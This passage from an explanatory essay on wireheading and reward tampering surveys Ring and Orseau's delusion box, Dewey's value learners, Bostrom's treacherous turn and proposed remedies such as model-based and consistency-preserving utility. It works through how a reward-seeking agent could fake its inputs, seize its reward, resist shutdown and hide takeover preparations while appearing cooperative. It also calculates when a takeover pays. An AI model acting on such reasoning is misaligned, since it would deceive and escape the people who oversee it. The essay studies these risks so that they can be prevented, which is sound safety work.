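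Orseau explained the intuition in an interview with Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute (Muehlhauser 2013, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*). He said that an agent can't surprise itself with information it made up, because it already knows what that information is, but that rewards are easy to fake. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal that an agent can't satisfy by faking its inputs, though he wasn't sure.

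Ring and Orseau's claim is weaker than the intuition. It covers an optimal version of the agent that already knows how its environment will respond, and they only expect a learning version to behave similarly. They also claim only that the agent won't use the box *consistently*, which allows occasional use.

Another weakness of the 2011 design, which Orseau acknowledged in the interview, is that it works only in deterministic environments. Random noise keeps ruling out deterministic explanations, but the agent never learns anything useful from it, so it might stare at an untuned television forever. Orseau accepted that one could call this self-delusion too. He was finishing a paper with Tor Lattimore and Hutter on a version without this weakness.

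In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) writes that the agent may prefer real observations to the box only if the box cannot produce all observations at random with equal probability and the agent cannot predict its environment. A box with a good random number generator could therefore provide the same kind of noise as the television.

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. This goes well beyond their result, since the agent resists the box because its goal is to learn, and its utility function includes nothing about the people who built it or the work they want done. Hibbard warned that such an agent could still take harmful actions to achieve its goal. An agent that could learn from people, for instance, might experiment on them.

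### When the agent's own code is at risk

Up to this point the agent risks nothing by using the box, because although its inputs may be false, nothing can damage the program that chooses its actions. Ring and Orseau remove this protection in the second half of the paper.

The inner environment now stores the agent's code and can read and overwrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever code is stored inside. Each action gains a third part, a proposed next version of the agent's code, and each observation includes the code that the environment actually returns.

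For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent. It scores 1 at each step if its code still matches the original and 0 if it doesn't, and it has no other aim. They then argue that an optimal reward-seeker with a delusion box can behave in exactly the same way. The argument uses a simplified case:

1. The agent's code can take only two forms. It is either the original reward-seeker or a "simpleton", which repeats the same ordinary action forever and sets the box to give a reward of 0.
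2. The reward-seeker can fake its reward and still receive full information about the inner environment, including the true reward.
3. An optimal reward-seeker sets the box to 1 and leaves it there. It therefore gets 1 at every step while its code is intact and 0 at every step after it has become the simpleton.
4. "The reward is 1" and "the code is intact" are then true at exactly the same steps. The reward-seeker and the survival agent have the same utility and the same horizon, so they choose the same actions.

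Ring and Orseau think the point holds more widely, and that real reinforcement learners with access to a delusion box could behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". They also think it reasonable to assume that an agent that must learn about its environment would end up doing the same.

The result adds a motive for self-protection to ordinary wireheading, because the reward-seeker in this model can lose its source of maximum reward and can still see threats coming. The box also gives it more to lose. Suppose the agent looks 1,000 steps ahead and expects somebody to turn it into the simpleton after step 100. It would lose 540 in total reward if it were working honestly for 0.6 a step, but 900 if it were using the box, which gives 1 a step.

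The box also leaves the agent freer to respond to the threat. A box user earns full reward from one part of its action, so it can devote all of its ordinary actions to self-protection, while an honest worker has to divide them between protecting itself and earning reward. Ring and Orseau don't discuss this, but it follows from their model, and it is the closest their paper comes to step 5 of the takeover argument.

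The equivalence depends heavily on what the replacement code does. In the simplified case, the simpleton sets the reward to 0. If it left the box at 1 instead, the reward-seeker would lose nothing by becoming the simpleton and would have no reason to resist. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a related thought experiment in which an agent is offered an extremely high reward for making itself unable to do anything further. A utility maximizer accepts, because it cares about its code only as a means of getting utility. A threat to the code therefore matters to it only if it also threatens the utility.

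Survival doesn't necessarily require aggression either, and Ring and Orseau show how fear can make a survival agent passive. They describe an environment that deletes the agent's code and restores it one step later whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent believes strongly enough in this rule, it never takes the action again, so it never finds out if the action later becomes safe.

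Ring and Orseau mention force only once, when discussing the goal-seeking agent. This agent has to blind itself to use the box, so it may look for a safe state first. They suggest it could reach one by hiding, negotiating with the environment or "eliminating threats". Their model doesn't determine which of these an agent would choose. It also doesn't include any people, either as owners of an off switch or as the source of the reward.

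The prediction-seeker faces a similar problem. It would also protect its code, but watching for danger exposes it to observations it may fail to predict. The knowledge-seeker protects itself too, since it has to stay intelligent to keep learning. But survival alone isn't enough for it, because an agent can survive without learning anything.

### Argued, proved and retold

Ring and Orseau deliberately call their results "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs. Hibbard (2012) likewise notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the arguments about the delusion box "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". He adds that the arguments don't depend on AIXI's particular way of weighting programs, so they apply to a wide range of agents.

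The argument about the reward-seeker is simple enough not to need a longer proof, but its assumptions are a difficulty. Ring and Orseau stipulate that the agent has become confident about the box and don't show how a real agent would get there. They show that the agent would prefer to control its inputs and, in a simplified case, to keep the code that controls them. They don't prove that it would come into conflict with people.

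Later accounts stated the conclusions more strongly. In 2012, Hibbard wrote that Ring, Orseau and Dewey had "argued" for them. Muehlhauser and Hibbard wrote in *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (2014) that the three had "showed" them, and that some artificial agents "will behave like drug addicts". This comparison omits the distinction Ring and Orseau had drawn between the reward-seeker and a human addict.

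Other readers took the results as a reason to worry less about reward maximizers. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* cites both 2011 papers and then sets such agents aside, first because they may wirehead, and second because they may never become superintelligent, since they don't model themselves and so can't protect or improve their hardware. The second objection doesn't apply to the agent in Ring and Orseau's survival argument, which receives its own code in every observation and acts to preserve it. Whether such an agent would do more than guard its reward became a separate dispute.

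### Dewey's alternative to reward

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) starts from the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines repeatedly improve themselves until they far surpass people. He asks which AIXI-like designs would still do what people intended after such an explosion. An appendix to the draft is titled "Ultraintelligent Reward Maximizers Behave Badly".

In Dewey's version the reward can come from people, so the appendix contains the part of the takeover argument that Ring and Orseau leave out. In Muehlhauser and Hibbard's summary, the agent finds and modifies the parts of its environment that generate its rewards. If human users provide the reward, the agent will try to replace them with something more reliable. In the earlier example, users who are satisfied with 60% of the agent's work give it a reward of 0.6 per step, while a machine that always approves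 gives it 1.

This gives the agent a reason to replace its users, but it doesn't establish that the users would resist or that the agent would harm them. The agent could build a machine that sends the same signal while the users carry on with their lives. A fight would also require steps 4 and 5 of the takeover argument.

Dewey's alternatives remove reward from the agent's goal. An *observation-utility maximizer*, or O-maximizer, has a fixed utility function *U* that scores whole histories of actions and observations. The designers have to write *U* correctly at the start, which is extremely hard if *U* is supposed to cover everything people care about.

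A *value learner* doesn't need the correct function in advance. It considers many utility functions and treats its experience as evidence about which one is right. For each available action *y*, it calculates

$$\sum_{h} P_1(h \mid \text{past}, y) \sum_{U} P_2(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

and takes the action with the highest total. Here *h* is a complete history that the action might lead to, and $P_1$ is the probability that it will. $P_2$ is the probability that *U* is the right utility function, given everything in that history.

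*Value learners & wireheading*, a later post about Dewey's design, describes a drone that is bringing somebody a sandwich and can fly to either the person's workplace or their home. To use invented numbers, suppose the drone thinks there is a 70% chance that the person wants it at work and a 30% chance that they want it at home. A delivery to the right place is worth 1 and a delivery to the wrong place is worth 0, so flying straight to work has an expected value of 0.7. If the drone can first check the person's calendar without reducing the delivery's value, and the calendar is always right, the expected value rises to 1. The drone therefore checks the calendar, because learning what the person wants is part of doing the job well.

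The outcome now depends on $P_2$, the rule for what counts as evidence, which Dewey leaves to the designers. A good rule would treat the calendar as a clue to what the person wants. The drone would then learn nothing from an entry it had changed itself, for much the same reason that a knowledge-seeker can't learn from facts it made up. Under a bad rule, the drone would take whatever is written in the calendar to be the person's wish.

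The difference matters when one wish is easier to satisfy. Suppose half of all home deliveries fail. If the drone checks honestly, its expected value is 0.7 plus half of 0.3, or 0.85. Under the bad rule, it can change the entry to "work" and expect 1. Armstrong (2015) calls this kind of problem "motivated value selection", works out conditions under which some types of agent would have it, and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

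### Is a value learner a reward maximizer in disguise?

Before the conference, Tyler (2011) recommended the draft in an online discussion group. Another member, Curt Welch, accepted the appendix on reward maximizers but objected that its argument applied equally to Dewey's own designs.

Welch argued that any physical machine must contain parts that calculate expected value and parts that pick actions to maximize it. One can therefore describe it as two machines, with the first supplying a reward to the second. A clever enough machine could alter the calculating parts whether the designer counts them as "agent" or "environment". Welch concluded that no form of intelligence is entirely free of the wirehead problem, though he thought there were many ways to work around it. For example, a design might tie the reward so closely to the rest of the machine that tampering would break the machine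 first.

Tyler agreed that such designs would probably wirehead unless somebody took special care, but he saw some difference between them. Designers can build the goal directly into an agent that judges outcomes itself, whereas when outcomes are judged outside the agent, it has to work out the goal from the rewards it receives.

Dewey replied that the two kinds of agent make different predictions when they decide what to do. A reward maximizer predicts the reward it will receive tomorrow, so it favors changes that would make that reward larger. An O-maximizer scores tomorrow's outcomes with the utility function it has today. If that function scores clean floors highly, the agent has no reason to replace it with one that gives every floor the highest score, because the floors would stay dirty and today's function gives dirty floors a low score.

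Hibbard raised a mathematical version of the objection. He proposed setting the reward at the last step equal to the O-maximizer's expected utility, which would turn the O-maximizer into a reward maximizer that behaves identically. Dewey answered that rewards in this framework come from the environment, so nobody can define them to equal something else.

The hardware is open to tampering, as Welch said, but that doesn't give the agent a motive to tamper. Later work supports Dewey on this point. Hibbard himself proved in 2012 that, under some usual assumptions, agents won't choose to modify their utility functions. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues found that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges the future by its current utility function.

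Dewey's reply doesn't deal with false inputs. Suppose the utility function scores what a camera shows. Without changing the function, the agent can put a screen showing clean floors in front of the lens, and its current function will give that future the highest score. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker has a fixed goal and no reward signal, but it still uses the delusion box to fake its inputs in this way. Removing reward from the design is therefore not enough if the goal still depends on what the agent observes. In 2012 Hibbard proposed defining utility on the agent's learned model of the world instead.

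Dewey left the conference thinking that most people had understood the basic case against powerful reward maximizers, but that almost nobody considered the problem urgent or thought it could be solved. Some told him they only wanted to solve the riddle of intelligence. Others said their own systems had many reward signals, such as hunger, boredom and loneliness. Extra signals make little difference to Ring and Orseau's argument, because an agent that can rewrite its whole observation can rewrite all of them at once.

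## Whether an agent that controls its reward would stop or take over

People who accept that a reward-maximizing agent would seize its reward button have long disagreed about what it would do next. In online debates about AIXI, they mostly considered three answers. The agent might press the button and do nothing else. It might build a spaceship and leave with the button, running on sunlight. Or it might kill everyone so that nobody could ever switch it off.

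### The case for an idle agent

The view that the agent would sit idle depends on the reward having a maximum. If the agent can get at most 1 per step and has 1,000 steps left, no plan can yield more than 1,000. An agent that is certain of getting 1 at every step already expects the maximum total, so it has no reason to build defences.

The view that the agent would stop fails if its reward has no maximum. The Next Web (2021) describes a cleaning robot that is rewarded according to how much cleaning fluid it uses, so it pours the fluid down the sink. The robot would always gain by using more. Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, a 2014 survey of machine wireheading, mentions a more extreme case in which a machine turns the matter of the universe into memory so that it can store an ever larger reward.

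Even if reward has a maximum and the agent is certain to get it either way, pressing the button quietly only ties with pressing it while conquering the world. Both yield 1,000, and the AIXI equation doesn't specify which action to take in a tie. The view that the agent would stay idle needs another assumption to break the tie, such as a small penalty for acting.

Some sceptics reached the same conclusion by supposing that the agent would hack itself more thoroughly. They argued that a clever machine would rewrite the memory that stores its reward instead of taping down a button. It might end up with a reward function that returns the maximum for every input. It then couldn't plan, because planning means ranking actions by the reward they bring, and every action would rank the same. One sceptic extended the argument to time. An agent protects its future because it adds up reward over many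 steps, and something in the machine has to count those steps. If the agent can rewrite the count, it can immediately give itself an eternity of reward, and it then has no reason to protect its future.

Something a little like this happened to Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s that could change its own rules of thumb and goals as it looked for interesting discoveries. Yampolskiy quotes Lenat's account of leaving it to run overnight and often finding it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its rules so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and then it avoided errors by doing nothing. In response, Lenat moved the code for the reward function to where Eurisko couldn't modify it.

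Eurisko is an example of a self-modifying program that disabled itself, but nothing in Lenat's account suggests that it predicted this before making the change. A reward maximizer would predict the result of hacking its reward, and it has to choose the hack while it can still plan. If it expects people to unplug the machine a week after it stops thinking, it does better to prevent that first. Changing its step counter would avoid this problem, but only if the counter is stored in memory that the machine can modify. In AIXI, the step count is part of the equation that defines the agent, so no action can change it.

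The sceptics had a better reason to doubt that AIXI in particular would defend itself. AIXI plans far ahead, but it has no concept of running on a computer, so it may never connect losing electricity with losing reward. One commenter concluded that it would keep pressing its button until the electricity ran out, possibly after doing a lot of damage. This reasoning applies much less to a machine that people could actually build, which could learn from a textbook that computers stop when they lose power.

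Another argument compares such an agent to an addict. Yampolskiy reports the opinion that a machine able to understand and change itself would never do useful work again, so nobody would have a reason to pay for one. He also describes a possible competition in which machines that wirehead stagnate and the others take the resources. He expects this to restrain machines up to roughly human level, but not a superintelligence without rivals. Hutter's drug analogy addresses only whether an agent would hack its reward, so it doesn't help predict what the agent would do afterwards.

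### Omohundro's chess machine

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro is often cited on the reassuring side. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless their designers counteract them. One is to guard against counterfeit utility, which is a high score on the system's internal measure of success when the system hasn't actually succeeded.

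Omohundro's example, which Yampolskiy quotes at length, is a machine whose utility is the number of chess games it wins. It keeps the tally in its memory, and wireheading would mean increasing the tally without playing. Like Dewey's O-maximizer, the machine judges this change by its current goal. It predicts that the changed version of itself would win no more games, so it will "work hard to prevent it".

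In a 2008 conference talk that he later published as a transcript, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) said that the danger depends "very critically" on how designers formulate the utility function. If they tell the machine to make the counter as large as possible, a small program that increases the counter does what they asked. Omohundro compares this to the rat pressing its lever. If they tell it to win games in the world, the problem goes away. A reward maximizer has the first kind of goal, so the 2008 argument gives it no reason to leave its counter alone.

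Omohundro argues in the talk that a carelessly designed chess robot would resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". It would resist because it can't win games while switched off. A robot whose goal is to increase a counter would have the same reason to resist. Omohundro doesn't make this comparison, but it follows from his reasoning, which applies to any machine that must keep running to achieve its goal.

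Tomasik (2014) argues more generally that wireheading might be rare, because some agents are too simple to manage it and others are clever enough to see that it would defeat their present goals. He calls the argument speculative, and it does not cover an agent whose present goal is the reward itself.

Yampolskiy doubted that even the clever agents would be safe. He argued that an agent making trillions of decisions a second would go wrong as soon as it was switched on, even if it correctly predicted the effect of changing its reward function 99% of the time. His argument assumes that the agent keeps changing its reward function. Most of its decisions would surely be about something else, and if it knew its error rate, it could leave the function as it was.

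### Bostrom's answer to the idle agent

The best-known argument that such an agent would take over is in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. He considers an AI whose final goal is to maximize the sum of its future reward signal, with later reward counting for less. The AI pleases its trainer until it gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that nobody can oppose it. Then it seizes the reward mechanism and fixes the signal at its highest value.

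Bostrom agrees that such an AI might look harmless, like a heroin addict who has dropped out, but like Tyler, he points out that even an addict has to secure a supply. Keeping the signal at its maximum may also take very little of the AI's time or intelligence. Because the AI values only reward, it would use the rest of its abilities to make the signal larger if it can, make it last longer, or lower the chance of an interruption.

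Bostrom gives the example of backup systems, where one more would always add another layer of defence. If the AI couldn't think of any other way to reduce the risk to its reward, it could build more computers to search for one. Neither project has an obvious end. Bostrom calls the result *infrastructure profusion*, in which an agent turns large parts of the reachable universe into equipment for its goal and leaves no room for anything people value. This could kill people even if the AI never attacked them, because the equipment would need the same land and energy that they do.

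Another of his examples concerns the certainty that the idle view assumes. An AI with the goal of making at least a million paperclips would still have a reason to continue after making them, because it can't be completely sure that it has succeeded. It may have miscounted or have false memories, and making more paperclips slightly raises the probability that it has made enough. Changing the goal to exactly a million doesn't help, because the AI can go on counting and inspecting the paperclips it has.

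An agent that has seized its reward button is in a worse position than the paperclip maker, because it has to be sure about the future as well as the past. AIXI can never be sure that its reward will continue, because some of the programs that fit its history deliver the reward until next year and then stop.

Bostrom also considers an AI that accepts the first plan it thinks of with, say, a 95% chance of success. He replies that this plan might be the one that uses the whole galaxy. His reply shows that such a design could fail, which is a weaker claim than the one about maximizers. John Danaher, who reviewed the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, didn't know what to make of these replies. He thought Bostrom was entertaining many remote possibilities, and that it was hard to say how probable any of them would be for an advanced AI.

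### How much a tiny risk is worth

An example with invented figures shows how small the motive for expansion can be. An agent that controls its button will receive a reward of 1 per step for a million steps, unless something takes the button away at the start and permanently ends its reward. If the chance of that is one in a million, the agent's expected loss is 1 unit. Using spare resources to cut the chance to one in ten million would reduce the expected loss to 0.1, a gain of 0.9 units.

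This gain is less than a millionth of the agent's total reward, and a person would probably not bother to pursue it. But the agent has no other use for the resources, so it uses them for this. A discount factor of 0.999 would reduce the value of its whole future to about 1,000 and the gain to about 0.0009, but the gain would still be positive.

The calculation assumes that the agent faces the danger only once. If the same chances applied at every step, the agent would expect a total reward of about 632,000 before the change and 952,000 after it, so it would have a very strong motive to make the change.

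The calculation also makes a more important assumption, that the agent gives up nothing and risks nothing by getting the resources. Suppose the agent plans to attack the people who might take back the button, and the attack has a one-in-100,000 chance of ending in the agent's destruction. On average, the agent then loses ten units from that risk and gains 0.9, so it does better to leave people alone. The safer the agent already is, the less it gains by removing them and the more certain it has to be of winning. So the calculation supports takeover by an agent that nobody can hurt, which is the case Bostrom describes, but not by one that merely expects to win.

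For an agent in between, leaving by spaceship looks better than it first sounds. One participant in the online debates thought leaving would be simpler and less risky than wiping anyone out, because nobody would bother to chase the agent from star to star. The same person suggested that many weaker AIs guarding the world's resources could make a hostile takeover too risky to try. But the agent would be leaving a planet it knows for unfamiliar places, and the people left behind could build another AI like it.

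In *Superintelligence 12* (2014), notes for a reading group on the book, Katja Grace lists other conditions that weaken the case for expansion, including aversion to risk, goals that take few resources to fulfil and short planning horizons. She also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thought that such scenarios "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence" and asked why a clever robot would want to depose its masters. His objection works against stories in which machines enjoy power, but Bostrom's agent takes power only where doing so makes its reward more secure.

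### When a takeover attempt beats honest work

So far the agent has had the button from the start. An agent that is still working for people has to decide whether to go after it. Suppose that honest work brings a reward of *h* per step for ever. A takeover attempt takes *k* steps, during which the agent gets nothing. It succeeds with probability *p* and then brings 1 per step for ever, while failure brings nothing more. With a discount factor *g*, honest work is worth $h/(1-g)$ and the attempt is worth $p\,g^k/(1-g)$. The attempt is better when

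$$p\,g^k > h$$

If *h* = 0.6 and *k* = 100, the rewards after the attempt keep about 90% of their value when *g* = 0.999, so the agent attempts a takeover if its chance of success, *p*, is above about 66%. When *g* = 0.99, they keep only about 37%, so even certain success would be worth less than the 0.6 from honest work. With the same *h*, the agent would never attempt a takeover that took more than 50 steps if *g* = 0.99, or more than 510 if *g* = 0.999.

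These thresholds depend on two harsh assumptions, that the agent earns nothing while it prepares and that failure is final. The agent might instead keep doing its job until it tries to take over, or people might simply put it back to work after a failed attempt.

| What happens | Chance needed when *g* = 0.999 | Chance needed when *g* = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reward while preparing, failure is final | Above 66% | No chance is enough |
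| No reward while preparing, failure means going back to work | Above 16% | No chance is enough |
| Full reward while preparing, failure is final | Above 60% | Above 60% |
| Full reward while preparing, failure means going back to work | Any chance at all | Any chance at all |

The last two rows no longer depend on the discount factor. A short-sighted agent is safe only if takeover requires it to give up some reward now, and an agent that can prepare in secret while doing good work gives up almost none. Detecting preparations and penalizing failure heavily are therefore more useful than the original figures suggest.

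All four cases assume that both a successful takeover and honest work would bring reward forever. If the agent expects people to replace it next year, honest work is worth less to it, so a takeover attempt is worthwhile at a lower chance of success. A similar point appears in the 2011 survival argument, about an agent that stood to lose its code.

### A motive that comes before the tampering

The calculation also leaves out the agent's choice of when to act. In the same chapter, Bostrom uses the term *treacherous turn* for the pattern in Yudkowsky's 2003 story, where an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to strike. The figures above can produce a treacherous turn. Suppose that *g* = 0.999 and the agent has a 70% chance of success today. Attempting a takeover now is worth about 633 units, compared with 600 for honest work. But if its chance will rise to 95% after another 100 steps, working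 until then and attempting the takeover afterwards is worth about 835. So the agent keeps working, and until it attempts the takeover it behaves exactly like an agent with no such plan.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) centers its restatement of the argument on this waiting period. The lead author, Yoshua Bengio, is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. The group wants developers to build AI that explains the world without pursuing goals in it.

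In the argument's opening analogy, a trainer can teach a bear cub tricks by giving it fish, but a grown grizzly that understands its own strength can take the fish out of the trainer's hands. An AI's equivalent of the fish is a number in a computer's memory. An agent that understands how its training works may notice that the same memory location received a high value each time it did well. It can then conclude that writing to that location is all it has ever needed to do. Doing so would bring the maximum reward at every step, even when people have asked for nothing.

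The bear analogy helps explain why the agent would seize its reward, but is less useful for explaining what it would do next, because a bear leaves once it has eaten enough fish. The agent adds up reward over all future time, so it never has enough. Bengio and colleagues argue that it would realise tampering alone wouldn't secure its reward, because the operators might notice and switch it off. It would also need electricity and spare parts indefinitely, and might have to control much of the economy to be sure of them. It would therefore hide its intentions and gather power until it could manage all this, because tampering earlier would risk losing everything.

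On this account, the possibility of tampering in the future gives the agent a reason to preserve itself and deceive people before it has tampered with its reward. Bengio and colleagues add that the agent might not care about the rewards it gets in the meantime, except as a way to avoid suspicion, because they are so small compared with what it expects later. Whether the agent would eventually go idle therefore matters less, because even an agent that would stop once its button was perfectly safe would have to make the button safe first, and people could lose control during that stage.

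The restatement assumes that a trained agent keeps maximizing the reward it anticipates even after people stop giving it any. It also assumes that the agent correctly predicts that an action it has never tried would work. Bengio and colleagues accept that this prediction would require a deep understanding of computers and machine learning. They note that AI companies are trying to give their systems that understanding because they want AI that can do AI research.

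## The view that agents can be designed without the motive

In nearly every version of the takeover argument, the agent's goal is the reward it receives. Some researchers think this way of stating goals causes the problem, and that an agent could be highly capable without wanting to seize its reward button. They hope to build machines that want the outcome itself, just as a person who wants a clean house wouldn't be satisfied with a photograph of one. Their designs remove different parts of the motive, but all of them assume that the agent's goal refers to what its designers had in mind, and critics mostly attack that assumption.

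An example makes the designs easier to compare. A cleaning robot looks after ten rooms, each with a camera that sends pictures to a scoring program. Every hour, the program gives the robot one point for each room that looks clean. By cleaning, the robot keeps eight rooms clean on average and earns 8 points an hour. It could get 10 by editing the program to report 10 every time, or by hanging a photograph of a clean floor in front of each camera. If it maximizes the points it receives, it will do one of these as soon as it can do so without being stopped.

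### Scoring the model instead of the picture

Bill Hibbard's 2012 proposal started from an example about his dogs. He couldn't see or hear them, but he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen, and that belief satisfied him. He reasoned that someone who cares about his dogs in this way will avoid any delusion that would stop him knowing how they are. A film is different because he knows it is make-believe, so it doesn't change what he believes about the real world.

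He wanted artificial agents to evaluate the world in the same way, using a *model-based utility function*. The agent first works out which program *q* best explains its history *h* of actions and observations. That program has internal states that the agent can't observe directly, such as the condition of a floor behind a photograph. The agent then scores those states:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

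Here *z* is one possible history of the hidden states, *P* is the probability that it is the true one, and $u_q$ is how good it would be. The history has to include the agent's own actions, so that a robot that hangs up the photographs remembers doing so. It then attributes the clean floors it sees to the photographs, and its estimate of how clean the real floors are doesn't improve.

Hibbard tested the idea on paper in two tiny worlds. In the first, the agent scores a point whenever its output matches a hidden on-off switch, which it can infer from two visible ones. It can also overwrite its readings of the visible switches, which gives it a simple delusion box. It guesses the hidden switch correctly 99% of the time with unaltered readings but only 50% with altered ones, so it doesn't alter them. In the second world, the agent has to predict a switch it can see. It scores an average of 0.875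 with unaltered readings and 0.5 with altered ones.

In both worlds the agent keeps its view clear because it needs the information to score well. But in a perfectly predictable world, an agent that has learned the rules no longer needs to look. Hibbard answers that the real universe is never that predictable. He also acknowledges that two examples don't prove anything about a broad class of agents.

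A harder problem is specifying the agent's goal. The designers write the goal before the agent has learned its model, so they can't point to the part of the model that the goal concerns. They have to supply a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and rely on an algorithm to find the part that matches it. Hibbard assumes that such algorithms exist and that designers will know enough about the world to write good descriptions.

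In Hibbard's second toy world, the result depends on what the agent's goal refers to. The goal mentions "the environment variable that is observed", which Hibbard takes to mean the switch itself. The switch and its *reading* are identical unless the agent overwrites the reading. If the algorithm matched the phrase to the reading instead, the agent could overwrite it at every step to match its own output, and would score 1 instead of 0.875. The cleaning robot's goal is ambiguous in the same way, because example pictures of clean floors fit both "the floor is clean" and "the camera shows a clean floor".

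In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) accepted that the design needs an accurate model, but thought that a bad model would cause much simpler failures first. For example, a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a robot that cares about camera images can have a perfect model of the floors, the cameras and the photographs. Such a robot makes no false predictions, so experience never corrects it.

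Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, adds that a learned model is always approximate, and so is any goal calculated from it. The robot should therefore revise its goal as it learns, but a robot that maximizes its present goal has a reason to block the revisions. Hibbard suggests building the agent in two stages. A system that takes no actions first learns a model of the world, and the system that acts comes later. The first system learns from the experience of many separate helper programs. Each helper talks to only one person, so none of them learns how to influence society as a whole.

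The other difficulty is that if the goal comes from people's own values, an agent could change those values. The robot might persuade the staff that they like dirt. Hibbard proposes judging outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another. If the robot is judged by the values the staff held before it spoke to them, it gains nothing by persuading them.

Even if all this works, it removes only the motive to fake success. A robot whose goal is actually clean floors might still lock the staff out because they bring in mud. Hibbard relies on accurately learned human values, as well as the model-based design, to prevent such harm.

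### Treating reward as evidence

Hibbard's design also gives up the main convenience of reward, which is that people can press a button when they are pleased without having to define what pleases them. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, tried to keep the button. Their agent is a version of Dewey's value learner that treats reward as evidence about a true utility function $u^*$, which scores states of the world and which the agent doesn't know at first.

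Their model separates the reward that people send from the reward that arrives. People look at the state of the world *s* and send an inner reward $\check{r} = u^*(s)$. The agent receives

$$r = d_s(\check{r})$$

where $d_s$ is the *self-delusion function*. If nobody has tampered with anything, $d_s$ passes the reward through unchanged. If the robot has fixed its meter at 1, $d_s$ returns 1 whatever people send. The function is part of the state of the world, so the agent's actions can change it.

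Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent that treats reward as evidence still makes exactly the same choices as an ordinary reward maximizer unless it is restricted further. Their example is about chess, but the same numbers apply to the cleaning robot. Suppose the robot thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the staff like clean floors and a one-third chance that they like dirty ones. Emptying its dust bag onto the carpet is worth −1 in the first case and 1 in the second, while doing nothing is worth 0 in both.

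The robot can both empty the bag and fix its meter at 1. With a dirty carpet, a reward of 1 is possible only if the staff like dirt, so the robot becomes certain that they do. By fixing the meter, it has manufactured evidence for a goal that is easier to satisfy, and it therefore values the plan at 1, the highest possible value.

Everitt and Hutter block this by comparing two predictions. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent will receive reward *r* in state *s*, taking any tampering into account. $C(r \mid s)$ is the probability that the true utility of *s* is *r*, judging by the agent's beliefs about what people want. An action is *consistency-preserving* if

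$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

for every reward and every state that the action might lead to. The agent may take only actions that meet this condition.

With the meter rigged and the carpet dirty, the robot is certain to receive a reward of 1, but it sees only a one-third chance that the dirty carpet is worth 1. The two predictions differ, so the rule forbids the plan. The rule allows the robot to empty the bag while the meter is accurate, but the expected value of doing so is −1/3, so the robot does nothing.

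For the allowed actions, the value simplifies to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s)$$

where *C*(*u*) is the agent's present belief that *u* is the true utility function. The received reward no longer appears, so the agent can't gain by inflating it. It can still learn from the reward it gets. Everitt and Hutter compare this to milk in a fridge. Deciding to look inside shouldn't change anyone's belief about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should.

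With this rule, designers don't have to list every form of tampering or find where a neural network stores the fact that its sensor is covered. They only have to compare two probabilities. Everitt and Hutter tested the rule in a small simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five conditions of the world with one of four settings of the reward sensor. The ordinary reward maximizer always chose the sensor setting that reported the maximum reward. The restricted agent chose only among states that passed the test, and for most parameter values none of those states involved tampering.

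The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. The problem could return if the robot acted more than once, because it still gives the dust-bag plan the highest possible value and only the rule keeps it from choosing that plan. Hibbard warns in his book that an agent maximizing something under constraints will choose actions that remove the constraints.

The designers also have to supply a list of candidate utility functions. One candidate might be that people want the meter to show a high number. This is a valid function of the state of the world, because the meter is part of the world. Everitt and Hutter point out in an appendix that it also agrees with every reward the robot will receive, tampered or not. Once the robot is confident in that candidate, rigging the meter satisfies its goal directly, and the rule offers little protection. Everitt and Hutter suggest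 that such candidates may start with too little weight to matter, or that designers could restrict the list. In 2022, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* made this ambiguity its central objection to reward-based designs.

### Editing the program and fooling the camera

Everitt and Hutter then worked with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, both of the AI company DeepMind, on a broader analysis that first appeared in 2019. The later version, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), separates two problems that had both been called "wireheading". Editing the scoring program is *reward function tampering*, while hanging photographs in front of the cameras is tampering with the function's *inputs*. A design can prevent one without preventing the other.

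The analysis uses causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for the agent's choices, diamonds for the rewards it maximizes and circles for everything else. Solid arrows run from each thing to whatever it directly affects. An agent can have a motive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its choices to one of its rewards, though such a path doesn't prove that the agent has the motive.

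In the robot's diagram, the path people want it to use runs from its choice to the condition of the rooms and then to the score. Another path runs from its choice to the scoring program and then to later scores, and the robot uses this path when it edits the program.

The remedy is to cut the second path. At time *k*, a standard agent maximizes

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\, \Theta_t)$$

where $S_t$ is the condition of the rooms at time *t* and $\Theta_t$ is the scoring program running at that time. The proposed agent maximizes

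$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\, \Theta_k)$$

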